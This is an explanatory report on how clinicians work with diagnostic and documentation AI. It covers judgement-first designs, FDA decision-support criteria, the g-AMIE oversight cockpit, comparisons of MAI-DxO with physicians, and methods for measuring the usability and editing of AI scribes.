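The dermatology study used a *judgement-first design*, in which clinicians commit to an answer before they see the advice. AICare instead shows its prediction as soon as the clinician opens the case. The AICare study labels some participants "AI-first" and others "Human-first", but these labels refer only to which set of five cases came first. Both groups saw the AI's prediction immediately whenever they used AICare.

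Asking clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice gives them something to compare it with. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. In human-computer interaction research, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such steps can reduce overreliance on AI. Zhu and colleagues recommend them to prevent junior clinicians from accepting advice passively.

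The step may also make people defend a first answer that was wrong. In the dermatology study, physicians kept 61 of 171 wrong answers even though CORA had given them the right one. Some may have done so because they had already committed to an answer, and others because they found the advice unconvincing. The study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it cannot separate these explanations.

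The CORA study shows that a judgement-first design is not enough by itself. All 46 physicians answered before seeing CORA's advice, but they still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when the advice was wrong.

Training does not seem to be enough either. Chanda and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (NEJM AI, 2026) in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy even though they had trained in AI literacy. This trial is stronger evidence than the dermatology study that wrong advice causes errors, because it randomised who received which advice. But the result concerns the quality of the advice and does not show whether seeing it later would have protected the physicians. Testing that would require a trial that gives some clinicians the advice at once and others only after they have answered, with the same mixture of right and wrong advice in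 both groups.

The extra time needed to ask clinicians for a first judgement is easier to predict, because they would have to enter an answer to every question, including those where they and the software agree. Some might enter anything to see the advice sooner. Asking for a first judgement also makes little sense for an alert about a danger the clinician has not yet considered, since the alert is meant to point out that danger.

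One practical advantage is that the software can then detect when the clinician disagrees with it and ask for an extra check only in those cases. In the dermatology study, this would have affected 30% to 36% of decisions. Chanda and colleagues suggest requiring an explicit check before a clinician changes an answer, though they have not tested this. When the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, CORA was right 78% of the time, so a check worded as a general warning to distrust the software would probably do harm. The check could instead ask the clinician which sentence in the source rules out their first answer. If no sentence does, the citation may cover the right topic without settling the question.

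### What independent review requires in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision support for health professionals from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
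3. It supports or provides recommendations to a professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The agency explains how it interprets these criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its current guidance. The recommendations are not binding, and developers can meet the fourth criterion in other ways. Citations provide only part of what FDA recommends for it:

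| What the clinician should be able to see | Does a citation provide it? |
|---|---|
| The software's purpose, intended users and intended patients | No |
| Which patient information the software uses, and how good that information must be | No |
| How the developers built and tested the software, on what data and with what results | No |
| The sources behind a recommendation, such as a guideline with its date or version | Yes, if it identifies the source and the clinician can open it |
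| How the patient's details match the source, and which details are missing | Only if the software adds this |

One of the agency's examples describes software that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It clearly shows which information it took from the patient's record, and the decision is not urgent. The software still fails the fourth criterion because the clinician cannot read the full study reports, and it doesn't show which studies best match the patient or give the warnings from the drugs' labels. Software would therefore need both to cite papers that the clinician can open and to explain why they apply to the patient.

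By contrast, software that lists treatment options for kidney failure can pass. It identifies the guidelines it uses, explains how the patient meets the guidelines' conditions for each treatment, and shows whether the record lacked any expected information.

In the dermatology study, Chanda and colleagues hid the names of the guidelines and textbook on CORA's screen so that a source's reputation would not influence the ratings. This was sensible in an experiment, but a commercial product would need to show clinicians which guideline a passage comes from and how old it is.

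The FDA also considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) contrast software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems with software that predicts them within the next 24 hours. The 24-hour prediction fails the criterion even if the clinician can see every source.

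The agency reasons that automation bias grows when people have little time. Its guidance supports this claim with a single 2004 conference paper on automated systems for urgent decisions. The idea is plausible, but time pressure cannot be the whole problem, because the dermatologists accepted wrong advice that seemed to have support while answering written questions with no patient waiting.

This exposes a limit of the fourth criterion, which concerns whether the software is designed to let clinicians review the basis for its advice, not whether their review catches bad advice. The physicians in the dermatology study saw the passages and judged each one. A system could give clinicians everything on the agency's list and still persuade them to abandon correct answers. FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability testing to check whether their design meets the criterion. For software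 that cites sources, these tests should include wrong answers with convincing citations, because that is where review is most likely to fail.

Software that fails a criterion can still reach the market, but FDA may regulate it as a medical device. Under FDA's reading of the third criterion, software that gives a single specific recommendation is normally a device. However, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

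How these rules will apply to generative AI is still unsettled. In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no change in policy. It considers judging risk by how strongly the software directs a decision and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the paper does not explain which generative AI functions count as devices. Comments closed on 19 October, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and companies had sent hundreds.

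## What it means to augment clinicians

US rules on decision support assume that a professional makes the judgement and that software only informs it. In this arrangement, called *augmentation*, AI improves a clinician's work while the clinician keeps judgement and responsibility. The term could describe almost any product with a clinician somewhere in the process. It becomes more precise once we specify who forms the judgement, who can change it before it takes effect, and who is accountable if it is wrong.

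| Arrangement | Who forms the judgement | Who can change it in time | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | The clinician, with the AI's help | The clinician | The clinician |
| Delegation with oversight | The AI | The clinician | The clinician |
| Full automation | The AI | Nobody | The hospital or manufacturer, depending on the law |

Augmentation and delegation differ only in who forms the judgement. A clinician forms it if they weigh the evidence themselves and could defend the conclusion without citing the AI's output. Who forms the judgement can change between tasks within one visit, so the two terms describe individual tasks rather than whole products.

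### Three test cases

A doctor who signs every AI-written visit note unread still talks to the patient and chooses the treatment, but the AI determines what goes in the record. Formally, this is delegation with oversight, because the doctor can change the draft and is responsible for it. But since the doctor never uses that power, the result is the same record that full automation would have produced, with a person to take the blame. The second question therefore has to cover whether clinicians have the time and information to change a draft, as well as the right to.

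A tool that checks a note the clinician has already written is the clearest case of augmentation, because the clinician has formed a judgement before the AI comments. The closest experiment, a randomised trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, concerns diagnosis. It tested a chatbot customised for collaboration, which could show the clinician's and the AI's views together with critiques. Clinicians who consulted it for a second opinion scored 6.8 percentage points higher than clinicians with conventional resources (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6), and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 points higher (4.7 to 15). The two chatbot groups did not differ significantly, so the trial gives no clear reason to prefer either order for accuracy. The order still matters to whether the tool augments the clinician, because a clinician who starts from the AI's opinion may never form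 their own.

When an AI takes a patient's history, whether it augments the doctor depends on what the doctor does next. Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) interviews patients by text chat. In a study published in The Lancet in October 2026, 98 patients in Boston chatted with AMIE before a primary care appointment. This was augmentation because, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*, the clinic could then receive a summary and transcript, but the patient still saw a clinician, who made the decisions. In an earlier experiment, a version of AMIE also took the history, but a doctor who never met the patient approved its diagnosis and plan afterwards, which is delegation with oversight.

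### A cockpit for approving the AI's plan

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier experiment. Its system, g-AMIE, questions the patient but must not give a diagnosis or individual advice. A second program screens each reply for advice before the patient sees it. When the chat ends, g-AMIE writes a note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later reviews all of this on a screen called the *clinician cockpit*.

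The team designed the cockpit after interviewing ten outpatient physicians for an hour each. The patient's main complaint appears at the top and the full transcript on the left. The note is in the middle, in four sections: what the patient reported, what someone observed or measured, the assessment, and the plan. The draft message is on the right. The doctor can edit both, then must either send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

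The doctor does not have to be available during the chat. By contrast, Vedadi and colleagues describe a live arrangement at the French telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate every chatbot reply within 15 minutes.

In the trial, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three had to withhold advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed the results in the cockpit without knowing who had taken the history, and a separate group of physicians graded the outcome.

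| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first, according to an AI grader | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Graders rated overall quality after review favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

Overseeing g-AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than complete text consultations had taken in an earlier study. Reviewers sent 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, but the graders approved of the reviewers' decisions in only half of g-AMIE's cases, most often objecting to how the reviewers had edited the notes. An approval rate is therefore a poor measure of whether doctors were right to proceed.

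The reviewers found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote much longer notes than the clinicians did. In interviews, they also wanted more ways to contact the patient or arrange urgent care. One of g-AMIE's errors shows why the transcript has to be on the screen. The system missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited the absence of such pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. That reasoning would seem sound to a reviewer who didn't know about the pain.

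These results probably underestimate the human groups' abilities. Clinicians rarely take a history by text while withholding advice, and those in the study received no specific training in it.

### The case for augmentation

Health systems generally require a licensed professional to take responsibility for diagnosis and treatment. Supporters of augmentation can argue that people can fairly be held responsible only for judgements they formed or had a real chance to correct. This is a strong objection to making doctors sign output they cannot check. But the argument does not show that doctors' judgement is better than the AI's, and lawmakers could move the liability to hospitals or manufacturers.

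One argument for keeping clinicians involved is that they have information the AI lacks, which can make decisions more accurate. A doctor can examine the abdomen, notice that a patient is struggling to breathe, or remember that the same patient could not afford the last prescription. In the Boston study, AMIE had neither the complete medical record nor a physical examination. Libnanews reports that evaluators who did not know who wrote each plan rated the physicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. Hospitals could reduce the physicians' advantage by giving the AI access to the chart, but someone would still need to perform the examination.

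*Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* argues more generally that AI can recognise patterns at scale, while clinicians judge the patient's wider situation. If the two make different mistakes, each can correct some of the other's. The benefit depends on whether the clinician can tell which is right, and physicians in the dermatology study found this difficult when wrong advice came with convincing citations.

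Supporters also point to the patient's relationship with the clinician. Adam Rodman, a physician at the Boston hospital, says in TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* that patients seem to trust medical AI because of their relationships with human clinicians. Patients rated AMIE highly for listening and putting them at ease, but worried about its honesty and the confidentiality of the chat. One clinician feared that AMIE's mention of lymphoma had made a patient anxious. A doctor can choose when to raise such a possibility and stay to discuss it.

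A pleasant manner is a weak basis for this argument, because the actors in the cockpit trial rated g-AMIE above the clinicians for empathy. AI might also help the relationship, as Google suggests in the title of its announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Clinicians who had read AMIE's report before the visit said it helped them prepare in 33 of 44 cases. That is their own impression, and the study did not compare relationships with and without the AI.

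### The case for replacement

To justify replacing a clinician on a task, an AI has to make fewer serious mistakes than the clinician, and the clinician's review has to add too little to be worthwhile. There is now substantial evidence that AI makes fewer serious mistakes in diagnosis, at least on recorded cases.

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system starts with a patient's initial complaint, then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which one language model played five doctors. The first kept a ranked list of likely diagnoses, the second chose tests, the third looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objected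 to wasteful tests, and the fifth checked the others' work.

MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency department cases, MAI-DxO was correct on 80.3% and the physicians on 46.8%. The physicians could consult reference materials. MAI-DxO's tests also cost an estimated third to half as much as the physicians' tests.

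A general-purpose model can do nearly as well without Microsoft's special design. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the difficult cases with a short prompt, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. Adding the panel of simulated doctors raised the score by only about four points, though it cut the estimated cost by about $3,000 a case. Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess found that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real past emergency cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

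There is also evidence that physicians whose review improves weaker work can make a better system's work worse. When the overseeing physicians edited g-AMIE's work, the graders judged that the diagnoses improved in four of the 60 scenarios and got worse in 13. The same physicians' edits improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios.

The graders may have disagreed with the reviewers about what a good note looks like, since many edits only shortened the text. Even so, a hospital cannot assume that adding a senior doctor to an accurate system will improve accuracy. And where patients have no doctor to see, they may realistically get no diagnosis without the AI.

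### What these comparisons leave out

The physicians in Microsoft's study were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams would usually handle such difficult cases. Test conditions may also matter a great deal. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues barred physicians from looking anything up, and the physicians got only 19.9% of the cases right. A later group with reference materials did better, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

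All the journal cases involved a real illness that was hard to diagnose, and Nori and colleagues point out that they therefore could not measure false positives. The emergency cases were more ordinary, but all of those patients were later admitted to hospital. A primary care doctor spends much of the day deciding that a headache or a cough needs no further tests, and neither set of cases assesses that judgment.

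Nobody in the study had to talk to a patient, either. A separate AI, the "gatekeeper", answered questions from the case record. In the 2025 version, it invented plausible results for any test not in the record. Physicians who checked 508 of its answers found problems with only eight. A real patient is less reliable and may forget to mention a drug or leave chest pain until last. Human clinicians had also produced the records, so their examinations and observations contributed to the AI's score.

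These gaps limit how far the results apply to a clinic, but they do not make it likely that generalists working alone would match the AI on the same cases. A larger problem for the debate about augmentation is that the published scores compare the AI with physicians who did not use it. Whether to keep a clinician involved depends on how the AI alone compares with a clinician who uses it.

Microsoft plans a test closer to real care. Consenting patients at Beth Israel Deaconess will use the system alongside their normal treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with what the patients' doctors decide.

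### Whether a team beats the AI alone

Reviews that pool several studies mostly find that AI helps clinicians. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combined 23 studies of cancer imaging. With AI, the share of cancers that clinicians found rose from 66% to 79%, and the share of people without cancer whom they correctly cleared rose from 82% to 87%, but the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. *Telemedicine and artificial intelligence in family medicine practice* pooled three randomised trials and found that AI roughly doubled the odds of a correct decision. The trials covered skin cancer, chest pain and an irregular heartbeat, so the average does not describe any one use well.

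A newer randomised simulation supports the same conclusion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% of those without it.

These results support giving clinicians AI, but they cannot show that clinicians with AI do better than AI alone, because they only compare clinicians with and without it. In a small study of traditional Chinese medicine, *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, the AI alone scored 33.80, physicians with AI scored 33.62, and physicians alone scored 28.97. The study used only five cases, so it is weak evidence about medicine in general.

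A simple calculation shows how a team can be much better than a physician and still worse than the AI. Take the accuracy in Microsoft's emergency cases, 80.3% for the AI and 46.8% for physicians, and suppose that their mistakes are independent:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 37.6% | 9.2% |
| Physician wrong | 42.7% | 10.5% |

A team that always recognised the right answer when either had it would reach 89.5%. At the dermatology study's rates for accepting right advice (64.3%) and resisting wrong advice (64.6%), the team's accuracy would be:

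37.6% + (0.643 × 42.7%) + (0.646 × 9.2%) ≈ 71.0%

Physicians working with the AI do 24 points better than physicians alone and nine points worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI while resisting wrong advice as well as they do now, they would have to accept correct advice about 86% of the time. If physicians and the AI tend to fail on the same hard cases, physicians would be able to correct fewer of the AI's errors, making it even harder for the team to beat the AI.

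Radiologists have shown a similar pattern. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the experiment, attributed this to *automation neglect*, which means giving a machine's output too little weight. This is the opposite of automation bias, and an interface that reduces one may worsen the other.

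Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases on which it is confident and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. This would avoid having a weaker reader overrule a stronger one. It would also fully automate the cases on which the AI is confident, so nobody would catch its errors on them.

### Learning to edit before learning to write

Clinicians who oversee an AI need to be able to recognise a bad judgement, and they have traditionally developed part of that skill by writing notes. A student who writes an assessment has to decide which findings matter and how they fit together. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, argue that reviewing a fluent draft does not naturally require the same effort. They cite the *generation effect*, the finding that people learn information better when they produce it than when they only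 read it.

Relying on AI could harm clinicians' skills in three ways. *Deskilling* is losing an ability, *never-skilling* is failing to develop it, and *mis-skilling* is learning the AI's errors as good practice. A senior doctor who stops writing notes risks deskilling, but a student who has only corrected AI drafts may have no earlier ability to recover.

Trainees have strong reasons to use scribes anyway. Raka and colleagues report that in the five-centre study of clinicians' time, resident physicians who adopted a scribe saved 94 minutes in the health record per eight scheduled hours, compared with 13 minutes for all adopters. In a pilot at Yale, the average workload score of 47 trainees fell from 56.3 to 43.3 after two months.

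We don't yet know whether this harms trainees' reasoning. Raka and colleagues say that no study has measured whether trainees catch errors in drafts, whether the notes they sign are accurate, or whether they keep the reasoning skills that writing used to build. The concern is based on general research about learning. It is serious enough to act on, because a hospital that waited for proof might by then have trained several years of doctors who could not review a draft properly.

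Raka and colleagues want trainees to learn to write notes first, then practise four skills: finding planted errors, judging whether a note reflects the reasoning in the visit, writing without AI, and deciding when to trust it. To practise the last skill, trainees would estimate how many errors they had caught and compare that with the true number. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* (Shafazand, Bowers and Jayaraman, 2026) adds a rule, which software could enforce, that learners must write their own assessment and plan before they see any AI draft. One of the paper's listed affiliations is Suki, which sells an AI scribe. Neither group has tested its proposals.

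### What each arrangement needs from the screen

To augment clinicians, an interface has to leave room for their own judgement. A judgement-first design could do this for visit notes as well as for advice by having the doctor enter a one-line assessment before the draft opens. Routine text such as the date would not need this step. For diagnosis, the screen should show the evidence so that the clinician can reach a conclusion. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 interfaces and found useful patterns for this, such as showing a patient's data beside data from similar patients.

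The screen needs to show more evidence when work is delegated, because the reviewer starts from the AI's conclusion and may never have met the patient. The cockpit's full transcript is a good start. The cockpit could also link each argument for or against a diagnosis to the patient's words, and list important questions the AI did not ask. On average, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs the scenario writers had listed. A good clinician would not ask about all of them either, but the reviewer should be able to see which ones are missing.

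The reviewer also needs to be able to question the patient and send them for urgent care. Since edits sometimes made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse, the software could show the reviewer the evidence behind a diagnosis before they replace it. A hospital would have to compare the original and edited plans with patients' outcomes to find out whether its reviewers were helping.

With full automation, no clinician reviews individual cases, so staff need to be able to set which cases the AI may handle, see when its error rate rises, and stop it. Patients need to know that no clinician has reviewed the result and have an easy way to reach one. The record should name the software as the source of the judgement, because a doctor's signature would lead the next reader to believe that a doctor had made it.

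## Testing usability

A screen can show clinicians the right evidence but be so slow or confusing that they ignore it. *Usability* is how well particular people can do particular tasks with a product in a particular setting. The standard ISO 9241-11 divides it into effectiveness (how accurately and completely people achieve their goals), efficiency (the time and effort they spend) and satisfaction (how they feel about using the product). A test result applies only to similar users and tasks, because an editing screen that suits a family doctor at a desk may not work for a surgeon holding a phone.

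Usability is different from safety, because clinicians may like a screen that makes it quick and easy to approve a wrong draft. For example, most of the physicians who missed errors in the faulty replies to patients still called the drafts trustworthy.

The two overlap when the task includes getting the record right. A doctor who signs a note without noticing a wrong dose succeeds if the task is to review and sign the note, but fails if the task is to sign a note with no wrong doses.

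### Formative and summative tests

Designers run a *formative test* to find problems while they can still fix them. A few clinicians try a prototype, the team watches where they get stuck, and the designers change the screen and test it again. The workshop in which four experts tried EndoExtract was a formative test.

A small group is often enough for this purpose. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* participants runs into it is:

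1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A usability test with five participants has an 83% chance of revealing a problem that affects 30% of users, but only a 41% chance of revealing one that affects 10%.

A *summative test* judges a finished design. The researchers first fix the tasks, measures and standard for success, then recruit people who resemble the real users. The test needs more participants because it aims to estimate how often people succeed. Even if 15 clinicians all complete a task, the true failure rate could be as high as about 18% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

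Summative test results go out of date faster for AI software. When a vendor updates the model, the drafts change even if the screen looks the same, so clinicians may no longer perform as they did in the test.

### Watching, timing and asking users

In a *think-aloud session*, participants say what they are thinking as they work. A screen recording might show a doctor pausing over a red word, but only the doctor's comment would reveal whether they were checking the dose or wondering what red meant. Talking also slows people down and may make them more careful, so these sessions are a poor guide to how fast they work or how many errors they catch in ordinary practice.

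Timing a task measures efficiency directly, but the result depends on when timing stops. If it stops at the signature, a doctor who signs a wrong dose after ten seconds scores as very efficient, and the measurement excludes the time a colleague later spends correcting the mistake.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures how demanding a task felt. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly they think they performed, usually on scales from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also compare the six scales in pairs and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times they chose it, and the 15 comparisons give:

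workload = Σ (weight × rating) / 15

Suppose a clinician reviewing a note rates mental demand at 70, physical demand at 10, time pressure at 60, effort at 60, frustration at 40 and performance at 30. The simple average is 45. With weights of 5, 0, 4, 2, 1 and 3 in the same order, the score is 56. The simple average is lower because it gives physical demand, which hardly matters when reading a note, the same weight as the other ratings.

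A low workload score could mean that the screen made checking easy or that the clinician did little checking. The performance rating does not show which, since a doctor who missed every error may believe they did well.

The *System Usability Scale* (SUS), on which the click-to-inspect interface scored 86.25, has ten statements, which participants rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as finding the system easy to use, and even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as finding it needlessly complex. The scoring rule is:

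1. For each odd-numbered statement, subtract 1 from the rating.
2. For each even-numbered statement, subtract the rating from 5.
3. Add the ten results and multiply by 2.5.

Suppose a doctor answers 4, 2, 5, 1, 4, 2, 4, 2, 4, 3. The odd-numbered statements contribute 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 16, and the even-numbered ones contribute 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 15. The score is 31 × 2.5 = 77.5. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and researchers usually treat about 68 as average. The score is not a percentage of tasks completed.

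None of the ten statements covers whether the software's output was correct. One is about whether the participant felt confident using the system, so misplaced trust in a draft could raise the score. Systems with similar usability scores can also produce notes of different quality. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial in which 18 emergency physicians used two commercial scribes. The physicians found them about equally usable, but one scribe's notes received significantly higher quality ratings (39 compared with 36.5).

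### Counting edits

Researchers can also compare the draft with the final text. The simplest measures are the share of drafts that clinicians changed and the share of words they changed. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other.

Two examples from *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* show why edit distance can mislead. One edit corrected the dose of an epilepsy drug taken twice a day, changing "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID". Counted in words, its edit distance is 2. Another edit changed the style, from "she's doing okay" to "patient reports stable condition", and has an edit distance of 4.

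A doctor may make few edits because the draft is good or because they read it carelessly. Fixing two of ten errors in one draft may produce the same edit count as fixing both errors in another. A high edit count is also ambiguous, since a careful doctor may be adding details that no scribe could have heard.

Companies use clinicians' edits to judge their own products. Abridge, for example, told KFF Health News that it monitors edits, star ratings and comments after releasing a model (HealthDay, 2026). If clinicians stopped reading the drafts closely, they would make fewer edits and the product would appear to have improved.

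### What clinicians change in scribe drafts

The study with the Keppra example examined what clinicians' edits were about in 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties at the University of California, Irvine, who used two commercial scribes. Eight coders labelled 713 edited passages and could give a passage more than one label.

| What the edit changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
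| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Medical terms and abbreviations | 11.6% |
| Certainty or tone | 7.2% |

Clinicians changed clinical content far more often than wording. Some of these edits look like corrections, such as changing a hospital admission to an emergency department visit. Others added specialist detail, such as when a hand surgeon replaced a general description with measurements for individual fingers.

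The researchers did not have the audio, so they couldn't tell how many edits corrected an error or whether the final version was right. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the percentages don't show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged.

### Estimating edits without an editor

Dartmouth's warning that editing AI replies may take longer than writing them is based on a prediction of how much clinicians would edit. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 144,000 of the study's 146,000 conversations served as training data. The tests used three sets of 100 to 300 messages. No clinician edited a draft, and the researchers did not time anyone.

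Instead, they compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. A language model took each sentence of the clinician's reply and looked for matching content in the draft. Sentences without a match were expected additions, and draft content left over was an expected deletion. The researchers then calculated:

precision = matches / (matches + deletions)

recall = matches / (matches + additions)

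edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the clinician's reply has four sentences, the draft has eight, and two match. Precision is 2/8, recall is 2/4, and the edit-F1 score is 0.33. The researchers interpret this as a 33% reduction in editing.

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt listing what good replies contain, scored 0.26. It covered 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of its own text matched theirs. This result comes from the partly synthetic set of 100 messages, and newer models may do better.

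The most informative comparison used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician. This draft scored only 0.24, about the same as the best AI. Clinicians answer the same message so differently that a low score does not show that a draft is bad. A doctor might also accept a sensible draft that they would never have written, in which case the method overestimates how much the doctor would edit.

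The study is more convincing about what the drafts lacked. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models with minimal instructions did so in 2% of theirs. Those models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

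Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if clinicians had to edit less than 30% of it. If they had to edit 75%, he thinks writing from scratch might be quicker. His colleagues say drafts save them about a quarter of their time on short messages. The team plans to measure editing time.

### Editing a draft or instructing the AI

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) timed nine eye surgeons in India as they answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The surgeons wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly, and changed other drafts only by typing instructions to the AI, which highlighted its changes. Three surgeons answered each question, each using a different method. Other doctors then rated the 432 answers without knowing which method had produced them.

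| Measure | Writing from scratch | Editing directly | Instructing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average seconds per answer | 52.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 |
| Drafts changed | None supplied | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average seconds when the doctor changed the draft | None supplied | 50.2 | 85.3 |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Direct editing was fastest overall because doctors left most drafts unchanged. When they changed one, editing took about as long as writing an answer. The comparison is a little unfair to editing, since doctors probably changed the worst drafts or the ones that answered the hardest questions.

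When a draft needed changes, instructing the AI to make them took longer than any other method, but doctors rated it the least mentally and physically demanding. The least demanding design may therefore not be the fastest. Doctors gave an average of 2.6 instructions, and as many as seven, for each answer they changed. The AI misapplied five instructions. For example, one doctor asked it to remove the third sentence, and it removed the second. Highlighted changes and a button for going back helped doctors fix such mistakes.

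Direct editing gave doctors more control but left nine answers with informal wording or mistakes in grammar and punctuation. The three doctors who did one session on their phones all preferred giving instructions there because selecting and deleting text was awkward. Sharma and colleagues suggest letting doctors switch between the methods, which fits these results better than choosing one for everybody.

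Other doctors rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. The AI-assisted answers were also almost four times as long, which may have raised their ratings for completeness. The doctors thought patients would prefer shorter answers, but no patients took part.

The study also shows a third reason for leaving a draft unedited: the doctor would have given different advice but finds the draft acceptable. By the study's figures, doctors in the direct-editing condition spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged. That is long enough to read an answer of about 60 words, so many of these drafts were probably read before they were signed. But counting edits can still miss disagreement. One surgeon said he had left in advice to wait a week before washing one's hair because it was "not completely wrong", although he would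 have told patients to wait two.

### Rating the quality of a note

Researchers can use people's ratings of a note instead of edit counts. The usual instrument is the nine-item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). According to *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, raters give a note 1 to 5 points each for being up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent. The total therefore runs from 9 to 45.

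Studies often change the items they score, so their total scores may not be comparable. One study dropped "up-to-date" and redefined "synthesised". Others add items on invented content and bias.

A total score can also hide lower accuracy. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI-written notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, and clinicians' notes for the same 18 appointments averaged 34.6. The AI's notes scored higher for organisation (4.67 compared with 3.89) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 compared with 4.83). With only 18 pairs, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but a better-organised note with a wrong dose could still get a higher total.

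A more basic problem is that raters may not agree. In *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested the instrument on emergency department notes, some written by human scribes. The correlation between raters' scores was 0.07, so one rater's score explained about half a percent of the variation in another's. The instrument also failed to distinguish good notes from poor ones.

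Scores for the nine items agreed closely with one another (Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is the maximum). This can happen if raters form a general impression of a note and score every item accordingly, so alpha can be high even when two raters have opposite impressions of the same note.

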